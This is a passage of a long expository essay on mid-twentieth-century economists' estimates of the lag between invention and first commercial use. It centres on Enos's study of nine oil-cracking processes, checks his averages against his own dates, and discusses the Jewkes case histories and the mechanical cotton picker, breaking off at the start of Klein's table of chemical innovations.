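# Mid-twentieth-century estimates of the time from invention to first commercial use

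## What the studies measured and why economists wanted to know

The invention-to-innovation lag is the number of years between the conception of a new product or process in workable form and its first commercial use or sale. For example, in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, the economist John Enos (1962) dated nylon's invention by the chemist Wallace Carothers to 1928 and its innovation by the chemical company Du Pont to 1939, a lag of eleven years. In the 1950s and 1960s, a few economists collected such pairs of dates for dozens of inventions, from the steam engine to the zipper, and calculated the average lag.

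Choosing the dates is difficult. For products like nylon, Enos dated the invention to "the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form" and the innovation to the first commercial application or sale. But he warned that an innovation may combine several new elements, each requiring its own invention, and that the beginnings of an invention sometimes appear in still earlier work. Another author could use a different rule and get a different lag for nylon without making a factual error.

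### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists usually divide a technology's history into invention, innovation and diffusion. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, traces this division to the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter in the 1930s. Grubler's example is nuclear power. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that a controlled fission reaction was feasible. The innovation followed in 1958, when a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began generating commercial electricity. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among firms or users after its first commercial use. Some forty years after Shippingport opened, the United States had more than a hundred reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity.

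The lag here is the sixteen years from 1942 to 1958. It leaves out diffusion, which can take longer. Grubler measures diffusion as the time a technology takes to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual extent. By that measure, American canals took thirty-one years and surfaced roads sixty-four, while cars replaced horses in twelve. Nylon's lag of eleven years therefore doesn't show how soon nylon became common.

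The lag also excludes much of the science behind an invention. The economist Simon Kuznets defined a technical invention as a new combination of existing knowledge that is potentially useful in production and takes more than average mental effort to produce. Kuznets (1962), in *Inventive Activity*, distinguished invention from scientific discovery, partly because scientists mostly do not seek a practical use and partly because one discovery can serve many inventions. He noted that inventions had often lagged behind the discoveries they drew on. Measuring from the discovery will therefore tend to give a longer lag than Enos would find for the same product.

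Enos and Grubler start counting at different points. Grubler dates an invention from the first demonstration that it is feasible in principle. Fermi's reactor meets that standard, but it was far from being a working power station, so under Enos's rule the invention would probably date from a later year and the lag would be shorter than sixteen years.

The word "innovation" also has two meanings here. Enos opened his paper by describing an innovation as a combination of many activities: making an invention, recognizing it, raising capital, acquiring a plant, hiring managers and workers, and developing a market. He likened the whole period from invention to first commercial plant to what Schumpeter had meant by "innovation". When economists compute a lag, they use the same word for the date on which that period ends.

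Any of those activities can fail, as Enos pointed out, and then there may never be a second date. Kuznets imagined a new device for making hairpins that works but costs more to use than the existing ones. Grubler describes a real case, in which nineteenth-century inventors registered more than a thousand patents on devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from throwing out sparks, which set fire to forests and towns. None solved the problem, which went away when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. Presumably few of the devices have a date of innovation.

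An average lag can only include inventions that have both a date of invention and a date of first commercial use. This is selection on success, because the sample leaves out abandoned inventions and those not yet sold at the time of the study. Leaving out the unsold inventions that will later reach the market lowers the average. An invention from 1930 that was still unsold in 1960 already had a lag of at least thirty years, but a study published in 1960 could not include it.

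### Why the question came up around 1960

Economists were interested partly because of a puzzle about economic growth. Moses Abramovitz's *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956) compared the American economy of 1869–78 with that of 1944–53. Between the two periods, output per head roughly quadrupled, capital per head about tripled, and hours of work per head fell by 6 percent. To see how much of the growth these inputs could explain, he averaged labor and capital with weights of three to one, roughly the ratio of their shares of national income.

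With both inputs set at 100 for the first decade, their combined index for the last decade is (3 × 94 + 297) ÷ 4, or about 145. Abramovitz himself calculated a rise of 44 percent. Output per head reached 397 on the same scale, so each unit of input produced about 2.75 times as much as before. His main calculation used the 1920s as its base, when capital was cheap relative to labor, and this made the contribution of the inputs even smaller. Inputs per head rose by 14 percent and their productivity by about 250 percent.

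Most of the growth in output per head, then, did not come from more labor or capital per head. Abramovitz called the unexplained part "some sort of measure of our ignorance". Robert Solow reached a similar result in 1957, when he attributed about seven-eighths of the rise in American labor productivity between 1909 and 1949 to "technical change".

Neither Solow nor Abramovitz had shown that inventions caused the unexplained growth. Rosenberg and Stern (2012) point out in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* that Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the relation between inputs and output. Abramovitz thought that his measures missed spending on health, education and research, and that growth in scale had probably contributed. Still, new technology was an obvious candidate, and if it accounted for much of the growth, it was important to know how long inventions took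 to reach commercial use.

A conference on inventive activity met at the University of Minnesota in the spring of 1960. Its papers came out in 1962 as *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, which includes the chapters by Enos and Kuznets. In his introduction, Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, gave several reasons for the conference (Nelson 1962). He started with the unexplained growth in productivity, then turned to the cold war, in which national security seemed to depend on military research. Economists were also coming to see firms as competing through new products as well as prices, and the new National Science Foundation had begun to publish figures on research and development that they could use.

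Until then, by Nelson's account, quantitative research on invention had relied on patent statistics, data about research spending and staff, and counts of "important" inventions. None of these measures the time from invention to first commercial use. Nelson also described a disagreement that bears on whether an average lag means anything. Some writers stressed how unpredictable problem-solving is and doubted that anyone could build a predictive theory of invention. Others thought general tendencies were predictable even if particular inventions were not.

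The conference papers contained material useful to both camps. One, by Andrew Marshall and William Meckling, showed that people in military research were poor at predicting how long a development would take. Enos asked whether the intervals between invention and innovation show "any systematic pattern". Poor individual predictions are compatible with such a pattern, since the average interval can be stable even when nobody could have forecast the individual cases. But a forecaster who wants to apply the average to a single new invention needs to know how widely the cases vary around it.

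Rosenberg and Stern credit the volume with establishing the microeconomics of innovation, the study of how firms and industries produce new technology, at a time when growth theory treated technology as arriving from outside the economy. They praise Enos's chapter for its evidence on small improvements and on profits, rather than for its estimates of lags. Nelson (2012), in *Some Features of Research by Economists on Technological Change*, recalled that the participants had been cautious about measuring invention and had treated their numbers as indicators of what they cared about, not as good measures of it. Readers can easily miss that caution when an average is cited on its own.

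### The Commission of 1964

Politicians worried instead that machines would destroy jobs. American unemployment had been around 3 percent at the end of the Korean War, and each later business cycle left it somewhat higher than the one before. Godin (2015), in *Technological Change*, traces the idea of a federal inquiry to November 1960, when a commission on national goals reported to President Eisenhower. Its report included a chapter on technological change by Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, and recommended a new commission to study how such change was affecting people.

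The idea took a few years to advance. In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) told a committee of labor and business leaders that Kennedy had last asked them to look again at automation and the displacement of workers, and Johnson renewed that request. In March, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Johnson (1964) proposed a national commission and wrote of lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty".

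The U.S. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 through *Public Law 88-444*. The Commission was to have fourteen members from outside the government and to finish by January 1, 1966. Congress wanted it to assess the past effects of technological change and its current and future pace, and to identify the industries, occupations and regions where workers were likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years. Congress also asked which community needs new technology might meet, how best to direct technology toward them, and what governments should do to support change and soften its effects. Howard Bowen chaired the Commission. Its members included Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the union leader Walter Reuther, and Watson joined in 1965 after another member died.

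*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, concluded that the fear about jobs was largely misplaced. It held that technology displaced particular workers in particular places, but that unemployment had stayed high because demand had grown too slowly, and fell once the government cut taxes. On the pace of technological change, the Commission drew on studies it had ordered from Frank Lynn and Edwin Mansfield, while stating that it did not endorse any of its experts' findings. The lag between invention and commercial use was relevant because the Commission was looking ten years ahead. If inventions take about a decade to reach the market, the important technologies of the next decade already exist.

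### Four studies and one average

People citing mid-century figures for the lag repeatedly name Jewkes, Enos, Lynn and Mansfield. John Jewkes, a British economist, published *The Sources of Invention*, a book of case histories of individual inventions, with David Sawers and Richard Stillerman in 1958. Enos studied processes for making gasoline and then, for comparison, assembled dates for products and processes from many industries, taking most of them from Jewkes's book. Lynn examined twenty major innovations for the Commission and divided the lag into the time before anyone committed money to development and the time after. Mansfield was mainly interested in how fast innovations spread from firm to firm.

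The usual summary of these studies is that an invention takes ten to fifteen years on average to reach the market, but Grubler cites an analysis by Gerhard Mensch of several hundred major innovations in which the typical span was about fifteen to forty years. "Ten to fifteen years" holds as a general finding only if the studies measured roughly the same interval and their averages follow from their own data, and neither can be assumed. The figure also depends on which kind of average was used, as five of the lags in Enos's table show.

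| Product | Invention | Innovation | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptomycin | 1939 | 1944 | 5 |
| Ball-point pen | 1938 | 1944 | 6 |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 |
| Xerography | 1937 | 1950 | 13 |
| Fluorescent lamp | 1859 | 1938 | 79 |

The mean is the sum of the lags divided by their number, 114 ÷ 5, or 22.8 years. The median is the middle lag when they are sorted by length, which is nylon's 11 years. Four of the five products took thirteen years or less, so the mean describes none of them well. It is this high only because of the lamp. Without the lamp, the mean drops to 8.75 years and the median only to 8.5.

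The standard deviation measures how widely the lags scatter. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For these five products it is about 28 years, but without the lamp it is a little over 3. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean. For the five lags, that range would begin at about minus five years, which would put the first sale before the invention. A standard deviation larger than the mean is therefore a sign that the lags do not follow a bell curve and that a few very long ones may largely determine the average.

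## Enos's nine oil-cracking processes

Between 1913 and 1950, oil companies introduced the nine gasoline processes that Enos studied. He had already written his doctoral thesis on their history before his paper, which describes the idea behind each process, who had it and which firm first used it, so his dates are easier to check than those in studies covering many industries.

### What cracking is

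Crude oil is a mixture of hydrocarbons, molecules made of carbon and hydrogen atoms. Refiners separate them by boiling the oil, because the lighter molecules turn to vapor at lower temperatures. Gasoline molecules have about four to twelve carbon atoms, kerosene molecules twelve to sixteen, and heavier oils more. Boiling alone turned only about a fifth of a batch of crude into gasoline, according to *Burton, Houdry, and Oil Refining* (2002), a history of the industry's engineering. The low yield mattered little while refiners mainly sold kerosene for lamps. After 1900, electric light shrank the market for kerosene, and cars created one for gasoline.

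Cracking breaks heavy molecules into lighter ones. For example, eicosane, a fuel oil molecule with twenty carbon atoms, can split into octane, a gasoline molecule with eight, and dodecene, with twelve. Refiners had used heat to crack oil into kerosene since 1860. In 1889 two English chemists, James Dewar and Boverton Redwood, patented a way to crack oil under pressure, which yielded a product that boiled in the gasoline range. Cracking also leaves carbon that fouls the equipment or the catalyst, and several of the nine processes were largely attempts to deal with that carbon without stopping work.

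### From Burton to the gas lift

William Burton, a chemist who managed refining for Standard Oil in Indiana, started looking for ways to get more gasoline from crude in 1909. His colleague Robert Humphreys first tried heat alone and then aluminum chloride, which was expensive and could not be reused. Next he heated oil in a steel tank under rising pressure. He got acceptable gasoline at about five times atmospheric pressure and 750 degrees Fahrenheit, roughly doubling the yield from a barrel of crude.

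Burton asked Standard Oil's head office in New York for a million dollars to build full-size stills. The directors refused, because oil under such heat and pressure might explode. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil. The newly independent Indiana company, which owned refineries but no oil reserves, backed the project and began selling cracked gasoline in January 1913.

Burton's stills worked in batches, and workers had to shut them down every day or two to clean out the carbon. Patents also kept many refiners from using the process. Several groups therefore developed continuous processes, and four major ones reached the market between 1920 and 1922. The Texas Company's Holmes-Manley process used an idea from Joseph Adams, an independent inventor. The Dubbs process began with a similar idea from Jesse Dubbs, and his son Carbon added a way of recirculating the hot uncracked oil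 to get more gasoline from it. Standard Oil of New Jersey introduced the Tube and Tank process, and the brothers Walter and Roy Cross developed the Cross process.

The next big change was to use a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer who raced cars and wanted better fuel, tried hundreds of them. In 1927 he succeeded with one made from oxides of silicon and aluminum, and he tested the gasoline by driving his Bugatti up a hill.

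It took nine years to get from there to a commercial plant. *Innovative Improvements Highlight FCC's Past and Future* (Avidan, Edwards and Owen, 1990) describes this period. Houdry moved to the United States and founded a company with the Vacuum Oil Company in 1931. Vacuum had just merged into Socony-Vacuum, whose profits fell from more than $41 million in 1930 to less than half a million in 1931. Temperature control was difficult and money ran low until Sun Oil joined in 1933. The first commercial unit started up in April 1936. It cracked oil over a fixed bed of catalyst, then paused while air burned the carbon off the catalyst.

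Other companies wanted a catalytic process that didn't infringe Houdry's patents. Jersey had been working on one since 1936, and in 1938 it formed a research group with several partners. The group's process used a fluidized bed, in which gas flowing through a fine powder makes it behave like a liquid. This let the powder circulate between one vessel for cracking and another for burning off carbon. Reichle (1992), in *Fluid Catalytic Cracking Hits 50 Year Mark on the Run*, dates the first oil through the commercial plant to May 25, 1942.

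Socony-Vacuum developed its own continuous version of Houdry's process, Thermofor Catalytic Cracking (T.C.C.), which moved larger catalyst pellets between two vessels with a chain of buckets. In 1950 a gas lift, which blows the pellets upward, replaced the buckets. A closely related process, Houdriflow, also used a gas lift.

### How Enos dated them

For each process, Enos chose the one or two inventions that he thought had first revealed its general idea. He chose two each for the Burton and Dubbs processes, so his table of nine processes has eleven rows. The lags below are the differences between his dates.

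| Process | Invention | Date of invention | First commercial operation | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton | Distilling hydrocarbons with heat and pressure | 1889 | 1913 | 24 |
| Burton | Distilling gas oil with heat and pressure | 1910 | 1913 | 3 |
| Holmes-Manley | Continuous cracking | 1909 | 1920 | 11 |
| Dubbs | Continuous cracking | 1909 | 1922 | 13 |
| Dubbs | "Clean circulation" | 1919 | 1922 | 3 |
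| Tube and Tank | Continuous cracking | 1909 | 1922 | 13 |
| Cross | Continuous cracking of gas oil | 1915 | 1920 | 5 |
| Houdry | Catalytic cracking of gas oil, with regeneration of the catalyst | 1927 | 1936 | 9 |
| Fluid | Fluidized bed of catalyst | 1929 | 1942 | 13 |
| T.C.C. (elevator) | Moving bed of catalyst, with regeneration | 1936 | 1944 | 8 |
| T.C.C. and Houdriflow (gas lift) | Gas lift for catalyst pellets | 1937 | 1950 | 13 |

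The lag for the Burton process depends heavily on which event counts as the invention. The process reached the market 24 years after Dewar and Redwood's patent of 1889, but only 3 years after Burton's own contribution, around 1910. Burton cracked only gas oil, the part of crude that boils between kerosene and heavy fuel oil, and designed equipment for it. Both starting points are reasonable, since Burton depended on the earlier idea but the 1889 patent did not describe a process that a refinery could run profitably. Counting from the first use of cracking in 1860 gives a lag of 53 years.

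Enos was frank about this. He called the selection "quite arbitrary, and the accuracy of the data questionable".

The invention of the Tube and Tank process is harder to date than that of Burton's. Enos dated it to 1909, when the independent chemist Carleton Ellis applied for patents on continuous cracking. But by his own account, Jersey bought those patents to protect a process it had already largely developed. The 13-year interval may therefore start from an idea that Jersey's engineers did not use.

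For the fluid process, Enos started from a 1929 patent application by W. W. Odell, a consultant. It covered reactions in a fluidized bed generally, and a further application extended it to catalytic cracking only in 1936. Jersey also began its research that year, so a lag of 6 years is at least as defensible as the 13 years counted from 1929. Enos himself wrote that Jersey and its partners developed the process in "the relatively short period of six years".

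The gas lift could have an even shorter lag. Enos dated the invention to 1937, but Avidan and colleagues describe Socony-Vacuum and Houdry's company developing their improved designs from 1947, three years before the first unit started. For T.C.C., Avidan and colleagues date the idea of moving the catalyst to 1935 and the first full-size unit to 1943. Each date is a year from Enos's, and the lag is still 8 years.

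The average lag depends heavily on which invention dates are used. With the earlier invention for Burton and Dubbs, the nine lags in the table average 12.1 years. With the later invention for those two processes, the average drops to 8.7 years. If the fluid process also starts in 1936 and the gas lift in 1947, it falls to 6.8. These changes affect only the invention dates, which account for nearly all the uncertainty because the date of first commercial use is much easier to establish.

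### The averages do not match the dates

For the eleven inventions, Enos reported a mean lag of 11.0 years, a median of 11 and a standard deviation of 4.6. For the nine processes, he reported a mean of 12.8 years, a median of 13 and a standard deviation of 3.0.

The medians are right if he used the earlier invention for Burton and Dubbs in the sample of nine. The other figures do not follow from his table. Its eleven lags total 115 years, a mean of 10.5, and the nine total 109, a mean of 12.1.

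| | Eleven inventions, as reported | Eleven inventions, from the dates | Nine processes, as reported | Nine processes, from the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.0 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Median | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The standard deviations in the table use the number of cases as the divisor. Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do to estimate the spread of a larger population, gives 6.0 and 5.3, which are even further from Enos's figures.

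A wrong date might explain why Enos's means don't match the dates. His means imply total lags of about 121 and 115 years for the two samples, each six years more than the dates give. If the lag of the Cross process were 11 years instead of 5, for example, both means and both medians would match those he reported.

No such correction can account for the standard deviations, because the Burton process's lag of 24 years is 11.2 years above Enos's mean of 12.8. Averaged over nine cases, the square of that difference, about 125, gives a standard deviation of 3.7 even if the other eight lags all equaled the mean. So 3.0 is too low whatever the other dates were. In the sample of eleven, Burton's two lags of 24 and 3 years alone produce a standard deviation of 4.6, which leaves no room for variation among the other nine.

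Enos may have left Burton out when he calculated the standard deviation. The other eight processes have a sample standard deviation (dividing by n − 1) of 3.0, but their mean is only 10.6, so the omission can't explain both of his figures. Later in the paper, he compares the spread in refining with that in a broader sample of thirty-five inventions and mistakenly gives the refining figure as 13.6 years, which is the mean of the broader sample. His conclusion that lags in refining varied less still holds, since the correct figure is lower.

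The errors in the spread are more serious for forecasting than the errors in the means, which are too small to matter much. A mean of 12.8 and a standard deviation of 3.0 suggest that a typical process takes about ten to sixteen years, but the dates support a range of about seven to seventeen.

Both ranges describe only successes. Enos noted that he had chosen all nine innovations because they were very successful. He could estimate costs for eight of them, about $60 million in total, and they returned many times that amount. His table omits an earlier attempt at catalytic cracking. In 1915 A. M. McAfee of Gulf Refining tried aluminum chloride commercially and raised gasoline yields by 20 to 30 percent, but recovering the catalyst cost too much for the process to spread. Counting from McAfee's trial instead of Houdry's success in 1927 would make the lag for catalytic cracking 21 years instead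 of 9.

### Should lags follow a bell curve?

Enos also considered how lags should be distributed in theory. He assumed that the many activities in an innovation follow one another, and that the time each takes is random, independent of the others, and drawn from the same probability distribution. The lag is then the sum of many independent random times, so by the central limit theorem it tends toward a normal distribution, even if the individual times are not normally distributed.

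The theorem also implies that the more steps an innovation has, the less its lag varies relative to the mean, which Enos did not discuss. Suppose an innovation has *k* steps and each takes *m* years on average, with a standard deviation of *s*. The mean lag is *km*, but the standard deviation is only *s*√*k*, because long and short steps partly cancel out. If the steps are so unpredictable that *s* is as large as *m*, the ratio of the lag's standard deviation to its mean is 1/√*k*. With a hundred steps, that ratio is one-tenth, so lags averaging 10.5 years would have a standard deviation of about one year.

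The ratio for the eleven lags is more than one-half, which on these assumptions corresponds to about three steps. Enos, however, supposed that the number of steps was "legion". Many similar, independent steps would have produced much more uniform lags than he found. It seems more likely that a few steps took most of the time or that delays tended to occur together.

Burton had a working method but could not build a plant until a court broke up his employer, and quick steps elsewhere could not have made up for that wait. Houdry's problems were connected, because the Depression cut his backers' profits while he still needed money to solve the technical difficulties. When one cause slows several steps, the delays add up instead of canceling out.

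The steps also sometimes overlap. Jersey's board approved a commercial plant in May 1940, before the company had a satisfactory way to circulate the catalyst. Engineers designed and built the plant while a pilot unit was still supplying the data, and they started on an improved model before testing its main new feature. Reichle attributes the pace partly to the urgent need for aviation gasoline and other war materials. When tasks overlap, the total time depends on the slowest one rather than on the sum of their times.

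The lags are also not independent, so the eleven rows contain less information than eleven unrelated inventions would. Enos described the four ideas behind the continuous thermal processes as quite similar, and doubted that all four inventors would have received patents under the stricter standards of his day. Three of those ideas date from 1909, and all four processes reached the market within about two years, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The fluid process and T.C.C. were both responses to Houdry's success, and the war affected both.

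Even eleven unrelated cases would be too few to test the theory. Enos acknowledged that such a small sample made a confident answer difficult, and he only compared the shapes of the actual and theoretical distributions by eye. The table below makes a similar comparison using the recomputed mean and standard deviation. It adds a second theory, in which a lag consists of just three independent steps that average three and a half years each. The length of each step follows an exponential distribution, so short steps are common and long ones rare. The total lag then has almost the same mean and spread as in the normal distribution, but with a long tail of slow innovations.

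| Lag (years) | Actual cases | Expected from a normal distribution | Expected from three exponential steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4–8 | 2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 9–13 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 14–18 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 19–23 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 24 or more | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two theories' predictions mostly differ by less than one case per row, and neither predicts that six of the eleven lags would fall between 9 and 13 years. The 24-year lag does not decide between them, because a normal distribution with this mean and spread would produce at least one lag that long in about one in eight samples of eleven. But the theories differ on how often an invention takes much longer than average, which is what a forecaster would want to know.

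Enos's theory also doesn't cover inventions that never reach the market. He treated the chance of success separately in a footnote, reasoning that it is a product of many probabilities instead of a sum, because the innovation fails if any one activity fails. He concluded that it should follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that results from multiplying many random factors. He did not test this, and could not have, because his data included nine successes and no failures.

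### What happened after the first plant

Enos divided the progress of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, so its length is the lag. The beta phase, or improvement phase, covers the gains made afterward as firms built larger units, adopted advances from other industries and became more skilled at running the equipment.

To compare the phases, Enos estimated how much labor, fuel, raw material and capital four of the processes used to provide the same amount of transportation. His index numbers use the new Houdry process as the base, equal to 100. He dated that stage to 1938, two years after the first Houdry unit started up.

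| Process and year | Stage | Labor | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, 1913 | New | 1,190 | 993 | 209 | 244 |
| Burton, 1922 | Improved | 194 | 538 | 129 | 189 |
| Tube and Tank, 1922 | New | 262 | 434 | 138 | 130 |
| Tube and Tank, 1938 | Improved | 94 | 310 | 80 | 70 |
| Houdry, 1938 | New | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fluid, 1942 | New | 17 | 228 | 74 | 62 |
| Fluid, 1955 | Improved | 8.5 | 76 | 54 | 93 |

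Nine years of improvements cut the Burton process's use of labor by 84 percent, fuel by 46 percent, raw material by 38 percent and capital by 23 percent. The Tube and Tank process, which then replaced it, used 19 percent less fuel and 31 percent less capital than the improved Burton process, but 35 percent more labor and slightly more raw material. Later improvements to the Tube and Tank process brought larger savings, from 29 percent for fuel to 64 percent for labor.

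When Houdry's process was introduced, it used about a third as much fuel as the improved Tube and Tank process but more of every other input. Enos concluded that the improvement phase was as important economically as the alpha phase, and that improving a process appeared to save more inputs than replacing it with a better one.

Enos's data support this for the two thermal processes. The evidence for the catalytic processes is more limited because he had no figures for an improved Houdry plant. The new fluid process used 83 percent less labor than the new Houdry process but more than twice as much fuel. That labor saving was larger than most improvement phases achieved. Later improvements to the fluid process cut its fuel use by two-thirds and its labor by half.

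The fluid process also used less capital in 1955 than in 1942, by about a third after adjusting for the cost of building refinery equipment. Enos's figures show a 50 percent increase because he measured capital in current dollars, and by his own index that cost more than doubled in those years.

From the Burton process of 1913 to the fluid process of 1955, wages rose faster than the prices of other inputs, and firms reduced their use of labor more than that of any other input. The labor needed for a given amount of transportation fell by a factor of 140, while the capital needed fell by a factor of about 2.6. Enos found that firms saved labor mainly by improving existing processes, and that two of the three new processes used more labor relative to most other inputs than the ones they replaced. He suggested that firms improve processes in response to costs, but that technical possibilities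 probably determine which radically new process they choose.

Landau and Rosenberg (1991), in *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries*, explain why gains of this kind are so common in chemical plants. Operators discover problems and opportunities only by running the equipment, and engineers need experience with smaller plants before they can design larger ones. The larger plants then cost less per unit of capacity, because by a common rule of thumb a plant's cost rises only 60 percent as fast as its capacity. A promising new process may start out more expensive than the old one, which has had years of improvement.

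The fluid process, for example, was no more profitable than its rivals when it came out in 1942, according to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, and owed its later success to fifty years of improvements. The first plant eventually handled about three times as much oil as its designers had intended. Two units from 1943 were still running in 1992, at more than five times their original capacity. Enos's table records a lag of 13 years for the fluid process, ending in 1942, when most of its economic benefit was still to come.

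## The case histories of Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman

Houdry's catalytic cracking process is also one of the 61 inventions in *The Sources of Invention*. Enos took the dates for 23 of his 35 wider cases from it, and later authors also took dates from it. But Jewkes and his co-authors wrote their histories to find out who makes important inventions, and the dates were incidental.

### Who makes important inventions

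Jewkes, a professor at Oxford, summarized the book in a bank review. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, reprinted his article as *The Sources of Invention* (1958). By his account, most people had come to believe that the lone inventor was disappearing and that useful inventions now came from the laboratories of large firms, which could afford the equipment and plan the results.

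To test this, he and his co-authors picked about sixty inventions that they considered a fair cross-section of fifty years of technical progress. The list ranges from insulin, radar and the transistor to cellophane tape and the safety razor. For each, they tried to work out how much individuals, firms of different sizes, universities and other institutions had contributed.

They credited more than half of the inventions to individuals, a category that included university scientists free to choose their own research as well as people working entirely on their own. Two musicians laid the groundwork for Kodachrome film, for example, and a watch repairer invented the self-winding wristwatch. Large firms produced nylon, Freon refrigerants and the transistor, while DDT and Terylene came from smaller companies or small research groups. Some cases had too many contributors to be classified. Jewkes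 thought the clearest conclusion was that no simple generalization holds.

Early readers mostly used the book as evidence about inventors. In *Science, Technology, and Government*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard (1959) cited its count of individual inventors as an argument against government-planned research. In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) cited the book as evidence that inventors in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries often knew a good deal of science. Nelson said his survey covered only how inventions occur, not their production or use.

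Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman chose their sample to represent technical progress, and it consists almost entirely of successes. In *Invention* (2008), the historian David Edgerton complains more generally that historians have covered only some of the technologies that later succeeded, which biases our understanding of invention. Jewkes's sample also includes a few items for which a first sale means little, such as the cyclotron, which physicists use to accelerate particles.

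Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969) published a second edition, which keeps the histories in a part headed "Summaries of Original Case Histories".

### Between invention and development

Jewkes used "development" for the later work of improving and exploiting an invention, and he limited the study to the period before it. He admitted that nobody could draw a sharp line between invention and development. L. Edward Klein, the director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto, repeated a comparison from the book in *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977). In his retelling, drawing too sharp a line is as foolish as trying to decide whether twilight is night or day. Night and day are still different, though, and Jewkes insisted that invention and development are too.

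He also pointed out that development can stall until someone makes another invention. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, later objected more broadly to models that depict innovation as a smooth, linear process. When a product needed a second invention during development, as with the Burton process, its lag depends on which invention it is measured from.

Jewkes wrote little about how long development takes. His article mentions that large-scale production of the zip fastener began many years after its invention, and that high-altitude rockets seemed to develop fairly slowly after 1945, but it gives no average. The averages people associate with his name appear to be other authors' calculations from his histories.

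Those calculations can lose information in the histories. In the FEE article, Jewkes says that companies became interested in magnetic recording long after the first crucial invention. Enos gives it a lag of only five years, because it was invented in 1898 and one small company brought out a commercial product in 1903. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only the five-year lag would think that industry had taken up the idea quickly.

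### The cotton picker

The mechanical cotton picker has one of the longest lags in Enos's table, at 53 years. Enos dated the invention to 1889, crediting Angus Campbell, and the innovation to 1942, crediting International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes what happened before, between and after those dates.

Cotton is difficult to pick by machine because the bolls, or tufts of fiber, do not all ripen at once. A machine has to go over the same field several times without damaging the plants or picking up bits of leaf and stem, which discolor the cotton. Inventors had been patenting pickers since 1850. Scientific American's *Improved Cotton Picker* described one from 1858, by two men in Macon, that pulled the cotton off with a moving chain of small pickers.

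Campbell built his first cotton picker in Chicago in 1889 and traveled south every year for twenty years to test improvements. He used spindles, rods that poke into a boll and rotate to wind the fibers around them. A comb-like part called a doffer then strips the cotton off. His pickers always collected too much leaf and stem.

International Harvester bought the rights to Campbell's patents. In the 1920s its chief engineer, Clarence Hagen, tried many kinds of spindle and repeatedly found that barbed ones did not release the cotton and smooth ones did not grip it.

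John Rust, who had picked cotton on his family's farm in Texas, found the solution. One night in 1927 he remembered how the morning dew had made cotton cling to his fingers. He got out of bed, licked a nail, twirled it in some cotton and found that it worked. A smooth, wet spindle could grip the cotton and still release it easily. Rust filed for a patent in 1928, and Hagen tried the idea and liked it. Hagen had started building twenty experimental machines when the stock market crashed and he shut the project down.

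Rust carried on with his brother Mack and very little money. In 1933 their machine picked cotton at a rate of 2,500 pounds a day, more than a field hand might pick in two weeks. The machine alarmed Southern newspapers and politicians because it threatened millions of jobs during the Depression. Rust was worried too, and told Time that if he sold it in the usual way, three-quarters of the workers in sharecropping areas would lose their jobs. The brothers offered to lease the machine only to growers who paid a minimum wage and did not use child labor, but the plan failed. Their machines also needed constant repairs.

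Hagen redesigned his own picker in 1940. He had the tractor drive backward down the rows, so that the machine picked the cotton before any part of the tractor touched the plants. Tests in 1942 went so well that the company's chairman announced in December that the picker was ready for production.

The innovation date of 1942 is therefore the date of an announcement. International Harvester built its "Old Red" picker in 1943, according to Invention & Technology, and opened its first factory for pickers in 1948. But the Rusts had sold a few machines to the Soviet Union, Argentina and Australia before they ran out of money in 1940. Enos accepted a first sale as an innovation, so the date could arguably be in the 1930s, although Rust later said that his machine had not been commercially feasible.

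| Start | End | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First patent on a picker, 1850 | Harvester's factory, 1948 | 98 |
| Campbell's first machine, 1889 | Harvester's announcement, 1942 | 53 |
| Rust's wet spindle, 1927 | Harvester's factory, 1948 | 21 |
| Rust's wet spindle, 1927 | Harvester's announcement, 1942 | 15 |

Enos dates an invention from the earliest conception of the product "in substantially its commercial form". Campbell had the spindle but did not use the water that made it work. If Harvester's machine of 1942 used wet spindles, as Hagen's earlier tests suggest, then 1927 fits Enos's rule better than 1889. Using 1927 would reduce the average of his thirty-five lags by about a year.

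Even the 15 years include a long interruption that had little to do with engineering. Hagen stopped in 1929 for lack of money and made little further progress until the Depression was ending. The machines then took a few more decades to spread. By 1969 they harvested about 96 percent of the American crop.

### Klein's table of chemical innovations

Klein wanted evidence for a debate about how long patents should last. He started from a 1973 article by Alfred Brown, who had used the case histories to compare the dates of major inventions. Klein then added information from the histories himself. One of his tables covers twenty chemical innovations. All but Teflon match an item on Jewkes's 1958 list.

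The table below gives Klein's dates and lags. The last column adds the lags that Enos gave for eight of the same innovations.

| Innovation | Invention | Commercial success | Klein's lag (years) | Enos's lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakelite | 1909 | 1913 | 4 | |
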